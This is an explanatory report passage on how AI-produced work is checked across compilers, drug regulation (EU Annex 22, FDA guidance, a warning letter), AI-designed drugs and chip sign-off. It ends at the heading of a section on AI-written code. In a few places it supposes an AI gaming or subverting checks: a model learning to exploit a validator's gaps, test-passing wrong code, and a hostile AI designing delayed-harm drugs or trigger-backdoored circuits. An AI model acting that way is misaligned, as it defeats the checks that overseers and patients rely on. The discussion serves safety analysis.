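The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. It shows only that the suspect compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2022 Courant, Lepiller and Scherer applied it to a version of the OCaml compiler and found no hidden changes of this kind.

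### AI models as optimisers and compiler writers

An AI model can take the place of the unproven optimiser. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, from 2025, Taneja and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite loops so that the processor handles several numbers at once. They gave the model feedback from tests, then used Alive2 to compare its code with the original. Some rewritten loops ran up to 9.4 times as fast as code from established compilers. Alive2 verified 38.2% of the rewrites on a standard set of loops. The others are not necessarily wrong, since Alive2's checks are often inconclusive.

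A developer could keep the verified loops and let an ordinary compiler handle the others. The developer would then have to trust Alive2 rather than the model, and Alive2 can miss errors. If it follows a loop for only 32 iterations, it will accept code that first goes wrong in iteration 1,000. An ordinary optimiser is unlikely to make many such mistakes, but a model trained to pass Alive2 might learn to make them. A validator proven correct would be much safer for such training.

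In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that 16 copies of the AI model Claude, working in parallel at a cost of about $20,000, had written a 100,000-line C compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The compiler passed about 99% of a demanding GCC test suite. To locate bugs, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then checked whether the kernel still worked. This provides the same kind of evidence as Csmith's comparisons between compilers. Nobody proved the new compiler correct, so its users would need to validate each translation to get a guarantee like CompCert's.

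Proving such a compiler correct may now be feasible. Leroy's three person-years were spent when people wrote nearly every step of a proof themselves. AI models can now do much of that work, as Claude did for con-leche. If proofs come to take little human effort, developers will have less reason to prefer a validator because it is smaller than the compiler, though they will still have to get the formal definitions right.

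### The source program as a specification

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as complicated programs with a simple specification. Researchers can define once what it means for a compiled program to preserve the behaviour of its source, and that definition applies to every program compiled. A direct proof of the compiler and a proven validator can both use this definition, so their guarantees are comparable.

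The definition is simple only once the languages have precise meanings. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, said in an ETAPS interview that one of the first challenges was to define C formally and realistically. LLVM had only an English description of its intermediate language. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for how one instruction handles undefined values, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under its own interpretation and still miscompile programs when combined with the others. The researchers had to help LLVM's developers agree on a meaning before anyone could say which part was wrong.

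With that work done, a compiler's user doesn't have to write a separate specification for each translation, because the source program determines what the result should do. Someone who asks an AI model in English for a new program has no source program to compare the result with.

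## Whether a generative model can be validated as a tool

When a company has no exact standard to check an AI model's output against, it may try to show that the model itself is reliable. It could test the model on a set of tasks, measure how often the answers are right, and then rely on the model for real work. Manufacturers validate sterilisers and monitoring software in much the same way. The approach works only if the test results are a good guide to the model's later output on untested inputs.

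European drug regulators have proposed rules for validating some kinds of AI model, but would keep generative models, which produce new text, images or code, out of critical manufacturing work. The FDA's proposed framework excludes no type of model.

### The European draft

The European proposal is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft addition to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors who work with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Consultation began in July 2025. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

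A model in a critical application would have to be static, meaning it does not learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use large language models or other generative AI in these applications. They may use these models for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

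Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a camera and an AI model to reject cracked vials. Before testing begins, an expert in the process describes the images the model will receive, including rare variations, and sets the acceptance criteria. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer first has to measure how well that process performs. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 90%.

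The developers must never have used the test images in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising them. If the manufacturer sets the test images aside from a larger collection, the developers must never have had access to them, and the storage system must log who opens or changes them. The manufacturer also reviews which image features led to the model's decisions. This could reveal, for example, that the model had learned to recognise the lamp used to photograph the cracked vials.

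Once the model is in use, change control covers the model, the system around it and the objects it examines, so a new type of vial could require new tests. The manufacturer also monitors the model's performance and checks that new images still resemble the test images. The aim is to keep the model in a validated state, in which the original evidence still applies.

Determinism matters less to validation than the draft's scope suggests. If a deterministic model classifies 300 representative images correctly, its error rate on similar images is probably below 1%. The same is true of a model with random outputs that classifies 300 representative images correctly on one attempt each, provided that neither the model nor the mix of images changes. Random outputs do make individual results less informative. A model that fails on a particular image 10% of the time will usually pass a single test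 of it, so testers have to repeat the most important cases. They may also find errors harder to reproduce and investigate.

### Less testing in exchange for more review

Two clauses of the draft let a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use must then include that person's responsibilities, and the manufacturer has to monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the reviews. A person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested.

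How well this trade works depends on the reviewer. Suppose a model assigns a risk level to deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, and gets one in 20 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes leaves one in 40 wrong. The manufacturer needs to know what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that most companies have much less practice at measuring this than at testing software.

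Bhandari advised a drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave a low or medium rating when it did not find words such as "sterile".

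In this case, a person had reviewed every output, which is the most that clause 10.5 can require. The company noticed the mistake only when it looked at the outputs together. It then changed its procedures to require a formal assessment before anyone could use the tool at a new site.

### The consultation and the final text

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the web page for a workshop on the draft, reports that the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. Many commenters also wanted a section on training data and bias, since the draft has detailed rules for test data but very few for training data.

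In May 2026 Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters had to decide whether they could base the rule on a model's impact on patients and product quality, and on how far the manufacturer can reduce the risks, instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

The EMA held its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed meeting of the drafters on the second. It asked experts how reliably guardrails (controls placed around a model) can prevent or catch invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked how guardrails can stay effective when the model changes, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (EMA, 2026) lists a speaker from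 an industry association to lead each of the six topics. The EMA also invited academics and regulators, but companies that want to use the technology had a large part in presenting the evidence.

Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date. The exclusion of generative models is therefore still a proposal, which the drafters are reconsidering, and it does not yet bind manufacturers.

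### Credibility for a particular use

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, published in January 2025, covers models that produce information about whether a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. The FDA asks companies to establish a model's credibility for a particular context of use, rather than to validate the model in general. It defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in how the model performs in that context.

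The process has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home after a dose. The risk is high because the model has so much influence on the decision and a mistake could be fatal.

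In the other example, a model uses images to check that every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. Mistakes would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. This resembles the car industry's rule that a tool needs less qualification if later checks would probably catch its errors.

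The FDA's reasoning is sound for a filling machine that underfills most of a batch, because almost any sample would reveal the problem. It is weaker for occasional faults, such as one underfilled vial in 1,000, because a small sample will usually miss them, as in sterility testing. For those faults, the decision still depends almost entirely on the model.

If the evidence is insufficient at the last step, the company can test the model more rigorously, improve it, add controls or abandon this use. It can also use other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, which is similar to the trade in the European draft. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to evaluate how well the two perform together. For models used in manufacturing, the company has to keep monitoring performance and repeat parts of the assessment after significant changes.

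The FDA guidance, which the US health department's database lists as a draft, does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs. A company whose model proposes a new molecule therefore does not need to establish the model's credibility under it. The guidance also excludes internal tasks, such as drafting a submission to the FDA, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

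### Why generative models are hard to validate

Several of the European draft's requirements are hard to apply to generative models, as Drapeau (2026) argues in detail in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. Drapeau considers the requirements reasonable but thinks they assume properties these models may not have.

A manufacturer that uses a vendor's LLM can't show that its test data is independent of the model's training data. Vendors train LLMs on huge collections of text that their customers can't inspect, so the test cases, or documents almost identical to them, may have been in the training data. A high score might then reflect memory more than ability.

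The draft contains a partial answer, to collect the test data after training has finished. If a vendor finished training a model in March, the manufacturer can test it on deviation reports its staff wrote in April. The training data may still include older reports that closely resemble the April ones, but this matters only if future reports will resemble the training data less than the April ones do. The manufacturer needs new test cases for each new model, particularly if the vendor could have trained it on the old cases.

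Drapeau's objection about vendor updates is harder to answer. When a manufacturer uses a model on a vendor's servers, the vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters. The manufacturer may not find out, in which case it can't assess the change. It could rerun a fixed set of tests every night, but these would mainly detect large changes. If an update introduces an error in one task in 1,000, a set of 300 representative tests has only about a 26% chance of showing it. The manufacturer could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, where it controls every update, but that model may be less capable.

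The draft also requires evidence about why a model made each decision. For simpler models, SHAP can estimate how much each input feature contributed to a decision, and LIME can fit a simple model that imitates the original around that decision. An LLM can also write an explanation of its answer, but Drapeau points out that this explanation is more output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. If an LLM had classified the packaging site's deviations, it might have written a sensible paragraph about the severity of each incident without mentioning that the word "sterile" was missing.

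A manufacturer can investigate this without relying on the explanation, for example by adding the word "sterile" to a report where it doesn't affect the risk and checking whether the rating changes. Such experiments provide good evidence about the features testers think of, but they can miss others.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Under the draft, a manufacturer should consider having a model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. But LLMs calculate probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and as Drapeau notes, a fluent sentence can have a high probability and still be false.

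The manufacturer can measure whether a score is useful. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and staff check the 100 with the lowest scores. If the scores are informative, those 100 might include 40 of the wrong answers, leaving 10 among the other 900. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 100 will include only about five wrong answers, leaving about 45. The scores are then almost useless, and the manufacturer needs another way to decide what people should check.

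Despite these difficulties, validation may still be possible for some uses. A manufacturer that keeps a model fixed, gives it a narrow task and tests it on enough recent cases can estimate its error rate on similar cases. The estimate is much less reliable when the task is broad. Drapeau writes that a model's ability to find and summarise old deviation reports does not show that it can determine what caused a deviation. This problem of generalisation is central in alignment research, where people may want AI to do work unlike anything they have tested it on.

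The requirement to match existing performance is hard to apply to any AI model, because most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people doing the work. Until they do, they can't tell whether a model that is wrong one time in 50 would be an improvement.

### Qualifying people and models together

Drapeau argues against excluding generative models because drug manufacturers already depend on people, who can respond differently to the same information from one day to the next. Manufacturers train people for particular tasks, give them procedures, monitor their work and make a named person responsible for important decisions, but don't try to make them deterministic. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes a similar point about visual inspection, which also varies.

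The analogy works for random variation, but copies of a model also share their mistakes. If 20 inspectors have different weaknesses, a second inspector will often notice what the first missed. If a company uses the same model at 20 sites, it may misjudge the same kind of case at all of them, and asking it again may only repeat the mistake. Managers also have long experience of how a trained person's skills carry over to related tasks, but much less with AI models.

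Drapeau proposes to qualify the person and model together, and compares this to the nutrient-medium tests of aseptic processing, in which staff carry out all their normal tasks. These tests evaluate people, equipment and procedures together, because a good room will not make up for poor technique. A manufacturer could similarly qualify a specific person to use one version of a model for one task. If the vendor updates the model or the person uses it for a different task, the manufacturer has to reassess the qualification.

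Under this proposal, the person has to catch mistakes that may be hard to see. An operator on a filling line can watch the process, but someone reviewing an LLM's report sees only the finished text, which can sound just as fluent and confident when it is wrong. Drapeau adds that automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system produces, makes this worse. The quality team that approved the misleading risk ratings had the same difficulty, since no single rating looked wrong.

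Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers working under time pressure can spot known mistakes, such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about what caused a deviation, or a changed fact. This is much better evidence than a certificate from a course on AI, but small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted mistakes, the result rules out only miss rates above about 14%, as with 20 sterile vials. Reviewers may also read more carefully during a test than in routine work, and the model's real mistakes may differ from the planted ones.

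### The Purolea case

The FDA has already warned a company for using AI output without checking it. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), warning letter 320-26-58 of 2 April 2026, describes what investigators found when they inspected the company, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* calls it the agency's first warning letter relating to AI.

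The company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures, and the master records that tell staff how to make and control each product. Nobody had adequately checked that these documents were accurate and met the rules. According to the FDA, this violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality.

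The company had also sold drugs without validating the process that made them. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

In the passage on AI, the FDA says that if the company resumes making drugs and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The FDA does not ask the company to validate the model, measure its error rate or explain how it works. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), does not think the FDA objects to drafting documents with AI. She noted that the letter focuses on what the AI produced and does not discuss what went into it.

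Under the European draft, if an inspector decided that writing drug specifications directly affects product quality, the manufacturer should not use an LLM for it, even with careful review. The FDA would allow it if a qualified person approved the specifications.

The case provides little evidence about how much a better or validated model would have helped, because the company had much more basic problems. Investigators found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. A more reliable model might have mentioned process validation, but the company would still have needed a person to approve the documents.

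For the drugs, the FDA insisted on process validation as well as product tests, and for the AI-written documents it insisted on human review. A qualified person can check a whole specification against the rules without using it up. But reviewing each document might not have revealed that the company had no process validation. To notice the omission, someone there needed to know the rules without relying on the AI agent.

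## Molecules and chip layouts: what the final checks cover

A company can test a drug molecule designed by an AI model without first showing that the model is reliable. The FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery. Chip companies similarly accept an AI-generated layout if it passes the checks they run on any other layout. Both fields accept AI-produced work readily, largely because they already had demanding checks. The question is whether those checks show that a drug helps patients more than it harms them and that a chip works.

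### From a proposed structure to a patient

Chemists first make the molecule and run assays, laboratory tests that measure properties such as how strongly it binds to a chosen protein. Most candidates fail at this stage, when failure costs least. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with generative AI, reports making and testing 60 to 200 molecules in each programme. If a programme ends with one candidate, more than 98% of its molecules have dropped out. The company says this stage takes 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years traditionally.

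Researchers then test the candidate in animals for toxic effects and signs of benefit. Success in animals often doesn't carry over to people, so human trials follow in three phases. Phase I tests safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers, and measures how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Phase II tests for a benefit in patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. After approval, companies and regulators keep collecting reports of harm.

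Historically, 40–65% of candidates have passed phase I and about 40% of those have passed phase II, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. For cancer drugs, it cites an estimate that the three phases take 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including the cost of failed programmes. Fewer than one cancer drug in 20 passes all three.

None of these tests depends on where the molecule came from. The design model proposes a structure, which trials then test in people, so validating the model would add little to what a good trial has shown about the molecule. But the factory makes tablets for as long as anyone takes the drug, and most of them reach patients untested. Trial results apply to those tablets only if they contain the same molecule, in the same dose and purity, as the tablets in the trial, and validating the factory provides evidence that they do.

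### Rentosertib

The FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), which names rentosertib as the most advanced candidate. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's AI systems selected the target, a protein called TNIK that is involved in scarring, and another designed a molecule to block it.

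*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a drug candidate, rentosertib, took about 18 months. Rentosertib reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and a phase I trial in 78 healthy people found it safe and tolerable. The paper notes that earlier drug targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis had failed to produce effective treatments, so these results could not show that rentosertib would help patients.

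Xu, Ren and colleagues published the phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who received what. The main aim was to test safety. The table uses figures from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
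|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The researchers judged the drug safe and well tolerated, but seven patients in the 60 mg group had serious adverse events, compared with three in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect on these events, at least seven of the ten patients would still be in the 60 mg group about 16% of the time, so the results don't show whether the drug or chance caused the difference. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

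The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 mL, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range for the true difference from slightly below zero to almost 250 mL. Patients want to live longer and breathe more easily, and lung capacity is only a proxy for those outcomes. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved in the 60 mg group.

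These results justify a larger trial but not routine use. Insilico's phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Although AI shortened the search for the molecule, doctors still have to follow each patient for the full year. The company announced in September that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug would be the first of its kind if it outperformed standard care and modified the disease (Proffitt, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

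### How AI-designed candidates fare

The most widely cited figures come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. According to ProMarket's summary, 80–90% succeeded in phase I, compared with a historical rate of about half, but only about 40% succeeded in phase II, which is typical for the industry. At those rates, about 85 of 100 AI-designed candidates would pass phase I and 34 would also pass phase II, compared with about 50 and 20 of 100 conventional candidates. More of the AI-designed candidates would succeed, but about 51 would fail in phase II, after researchers had found them safe enough to give to patients.

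More recent data point the same way. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' other programmes. Phase II rates were about equal, and there were too few phase III results to analyse.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Success in phase I depends mainly on the molecule, for example on whether the body absorbs it well and tolerates it, while success in phase II depends on whether blocking the target helps against the disease. AI models may therefore have become good at designing molecules without becoming much better at choosing targets.

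Bender and colleagues, cited in the review of cancer drug discovery, suggest that AI companies have mostly worked on well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data are consistent with this, since most of the AI programmes designed molecules for known targets. Roland compared companies of the same type and size, but their targets may not have been equally difficult. Some of the AI companies' advantage in phase I could therefore come from choosing easier problems.

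The samples are also very small. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a PitchBook analysis in which AI-focused companies had a 40% success rate in phase II, compared with an industry average of 29%. PitchBook, a financial data company, noted that these companies had completed only 10 trials. Four successes in 10 trials would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

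Several AI-derived drug candidates have already failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. These failures are evidence that trials can screen out AI-derived drugs that don't work.

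### What trials miss

A trial can miss harms that are rare, slow to appear or confined to people who did not take part. Suppose rentosertib causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, and half of the 320 patients in the phase III trial receive it. The chance of seeing at least one such reaction among those 160 patients is about 15%. If none occurs, the trial rules out only rates above about 1.9%. A 52-week trial also provides no direct evidence about harm that begins in the third year.

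Monitoring after approval can find some of these harms because many more people take the drug. If 100,000 patients took it, a reaction this common would occur about 100 times. Doctors would probably notice an unusual reaction, such as sudden liver failure in young adults, but they could easily miss a small increase in heart attacks among older patients, among whom heart attacks are already common. Monitoring also finds a harm only after it has hurt someone.

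These gaps affect every new drug, whoever designed it. They would matter more for AI-designed drugs if the models tended to produce molecules whose rare or delayed effects were unusual, but too few of these drugs are in use yet to find out.

### How engineers sign off a chip layout

Chip engineers write code that describes what a circuit should do. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software places the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout, the set of shapes the factory will print. Engineers run a series of sign-off checks before tape-out, the step in which they send the layout to the factory.

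A design-rule check compares the shapes with the factory's limits. If wires must be at least 50 nanometres apart and two of them are only 40 apart, the check reports an error. A layout-versus-schematic check then works out which circuit the shapes would produce and compares it with the netlist. If two wires touch by accident, the circuit will have one connection where the netlist has two.

Timing analysis checks that signals arrive in time. A chip that runs at one gigahertz has 1,000 picoseconds between clock ticks. If a signal spends 700 picoseconds in gates and 200 in wires, and the receiving circuit needs another 50 to capture it, the signal has 50 picoseconds to spare. If a new layout moves a memory block farther away and the time in wires rises to 300 picoseconds, the signal will be 50 picoseconds late.

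Logical equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit, much as translation validation compares two versions of a program. An optimiser might replace "(a and b) or (a and c)" with "a and (b or c)", which needs fewer gates. The checker proves that the two give the same result for every combination of inputs. If it runs out of time on a difficult circuit, engineers have to simplify the problem or find other evidence of equivalence.

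Engineers also simulate the design to see whether it does what they want. The table shows how much each check covers.

| Check | What it covers | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Every shape | The factory's rules |
| Layout versus schematic | Every component and connection | The netlist |
| Timing analysis | Every path that engineers have not excluded, at chosen temperatures and voltages | Estimates of delay |
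| Logical equivalence | Every input | The original circuit |
| Simulation | The tests engineers choose | The expected results |

All the checks except simulation are exhaustive within the limits shown in the table. The checks suit AI-generated layouts well because they cover most of what a placement tool could break. A tool that only moves components can make a chip slow, large or impossible to manufacture, but if it changed the chip's logic, the comparison with the netlist would probably expose the error. However, even a perfect layout will reproduce any mistake in the original design.

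### AlphaChip: a valid layout and a better method

Google's AlphaChip places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI agent puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and other software then arranges the smaller components. The agent's reward depends on wire length, component density and wiring congestion. These are quick to estimate, whereas the final power use, speed and area are known only once the layout is nearly finished.

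In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, AlphaChip's developers wrote that in under six hours it could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. This is a claim about a method, and sign-off checks can establish that a particular layout is valid but not that the method behind it is better than the alternatives.

There is good evidence that AlphaChip produces valid layouts. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in one generation of its TPU chips for AI, 15 in the next and 25 in the following one, Trillium. Google also used seven in Axion, a data centre processor, and MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. Google is unlikely to have manufactured layouts that failed sign-off. But we can't tell from the chips how well another method would have placed the same blocks.

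Cheng and colleagues tried to answer that question with Google's open-source version and designs that other researchers could use. In a 2023 conference paper, they compared that version with several methods, including simulated annealing, which makes many small random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse. They found that annealing and human experts did better.

Goldie and colleagues replied that this test was unfair. AlphaChip learns from practice layouts before it sees a new block, and the critics had skipped this pre-training. When laying out one processor, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also objected that the critics had collected experience with 26 programs instead of 512, used half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested chips made with older technology.

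Cheng and colleagues then revised their study to meet these objections. They started from the pre-trained model Google had released in August 2024, increased the number of collecting programs to 256, doubled the training rounds and added designs for more modern chips. They still found that annealing and human experts did better, while using far less computing power. They argue that using fewer collecting programs slows training but doesn't make the final layouts worse.

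Goldie and colleagues also cite a blind comparison inside Google in May 2020. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat another on 15, lost on one and tied on four. Licences prevent Google from publishing the details, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and upheld it in 2024 with an addendum that clarified the methods. According to Cheng and colleagues, neither the paper's data nor its code was fully available as of November 2025.

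The critics have the stronger public evidence about the version Google released. Their results don't establish how well Google's internal version works on Google's own blocks, where it may have had more relevant training. To settle that, both sides would need to run their methods on the same modern blocks with agreed resources and compare the finished layouts.

An engineer with one block to place can avoid the dispute by trying several methods and keeping the best result, though choosing the best may still require judgement. In one of Goldie and colleagues' experiments on a TPU block, one layout had 0.8% less wire than another but slightly worse timing. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other factors, including power delivery and how easily the wires can be routed. An agent trained on a few simple measures may neglect the others, although later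 checks would catch many of the problems this causes.

Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to persuade Google's TPU team to use AlphaChip's layouts, even after these were beating human experts' layouts on the usual measures. They think the caution made sense because the team had to avoid unnecessary risks.

### When AI changes the circuit

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a matrix multiplication circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. The TPU's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. Software used later in Google's design process had found the same saving independently, so the practical gain was small.

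AlphaChip decides where a circuit's components go, while AlphaEvolve changed the circuit itself. Engineers could compare the changed circuit with the working version they already had, just as a compiler's user has the source program. If an AI model designs a new circuit from a written description, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so engineers have to rely much more on simulation and on the properties they think to specify.

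The strength of the check can vary within one project. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) is about software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. For one encryption scheme, AlphaEvolve made a central operation 2.5 times as fast, and the researchers checked the answer for every value in a small lookup table. For another, it made two operations 1.18 and 1.3 times as fast, and the researchers checked them on a hidden set of examples.

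Passing the hidden examples doesn't rule out errors on other inputs. The check of the lookup table is stronger, though it isn't a proof either. A three-bit table has only eight values, but each can be encrypted in a huge number of ways, and the code might fail on some of those encryptions.

### How often the first chip works

Despite all these checks, the first manufactured version of a chip is rarely good enough to sell. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the rate was historically about 30% and had fallen to 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

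Siemens EDA, the study's sponsor, sells software for checking chips, so it benefits if companies believe they need more checking. It surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on custom chips. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is only about 16 people. It also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. Even so, a large majority of the respondents had to manufacture their chip more than once.

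This does not mean the exhaustive checks failed. Logic errors remain a major cause of new versions, and respondents also reported problems with built-in software, security, power and timing. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a chip can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. For example, a power-saving feature and a memory controller might each work as specified, but the chip could lose data if it goes to sleep during a write. Engineers will miss this if no specification or test covers the combination.

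The survey shows that passing sign-off is weak evidence that a whole new chip will work. Passing is much stronger evidence that an AI-generated layout will work if the circuit it lays out already does. The survey doesn't compare AI-designed chips with others, so it can't show whether AI has made designs better or worse.

### What the checks cost, and when process evidence would help

Bilodeau cites an estimate that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Trials also took longer in 2025, and the gaps between them grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). Siemens EDA found that checking a chip's design takes about half of a project's time and that most chip projects run late. If the first version fails, the company has to fix the design, pay the factory again and wait months for new chips.

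Process evidence could reduce these costs by showing which candidates are worth testing. At a 40% success rate, a company needs 25 phase II trials to find 10 drugs that pass. With a design model whose drugs had a proven success rate of 60%, it would need about 17. The saving could far exceed the cost of evaluating the model, but the trials needed to measure the success rate take years.

A trial is an imperfect check, so the share of passing drugs that don't work also depends on the generator that produced the candidates. Suppose a trial passes 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half of the candidates work, fewer than 3% of those that pass will be useless, but if only one in 20 works, about a third will be. A company that used AI to send many more weak candidates into trials would therefore make each success less convincing, unless it spent the time and money to repeat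 successful trials.

For chips, the best reason to collect process evidence is that AI now helps with the checking too. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Writing tests is one of the main uses. If the same model designs a circuit and writes its tests, it may misread the specification the same way in both. Engineers can plant errors to measure what the tests catch, as Drapeau proposes for human reviewers, but the planted errors should include misread specifications as well as simple coding mistakes.

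Carlsmith's worry about solar cells designed to pass their tests applies to both fields. A capable and hostile AI system could design a molecule to cause harm in the fifth year, and a year-long trial in 320 people would be a poor test of it. It could also design a circuit that behaves normally until it receives a particular 128-bit number, which random tests would almost certainly never include.

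## AI-written code: what passing the tests shows

Software tests run in seconds, so developers can have a model attempt programming tasks millions of times and reward the attempts that pass. A drug company can't train a design model this way on the results of large clinical trials, because each trial takes years. This kind of training has made models much better at programming. But it rewards any code that passes, including wrong code that the tests don't catch, so a pass may become weaker evidence that the code is right.

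### A function that passes ten tests

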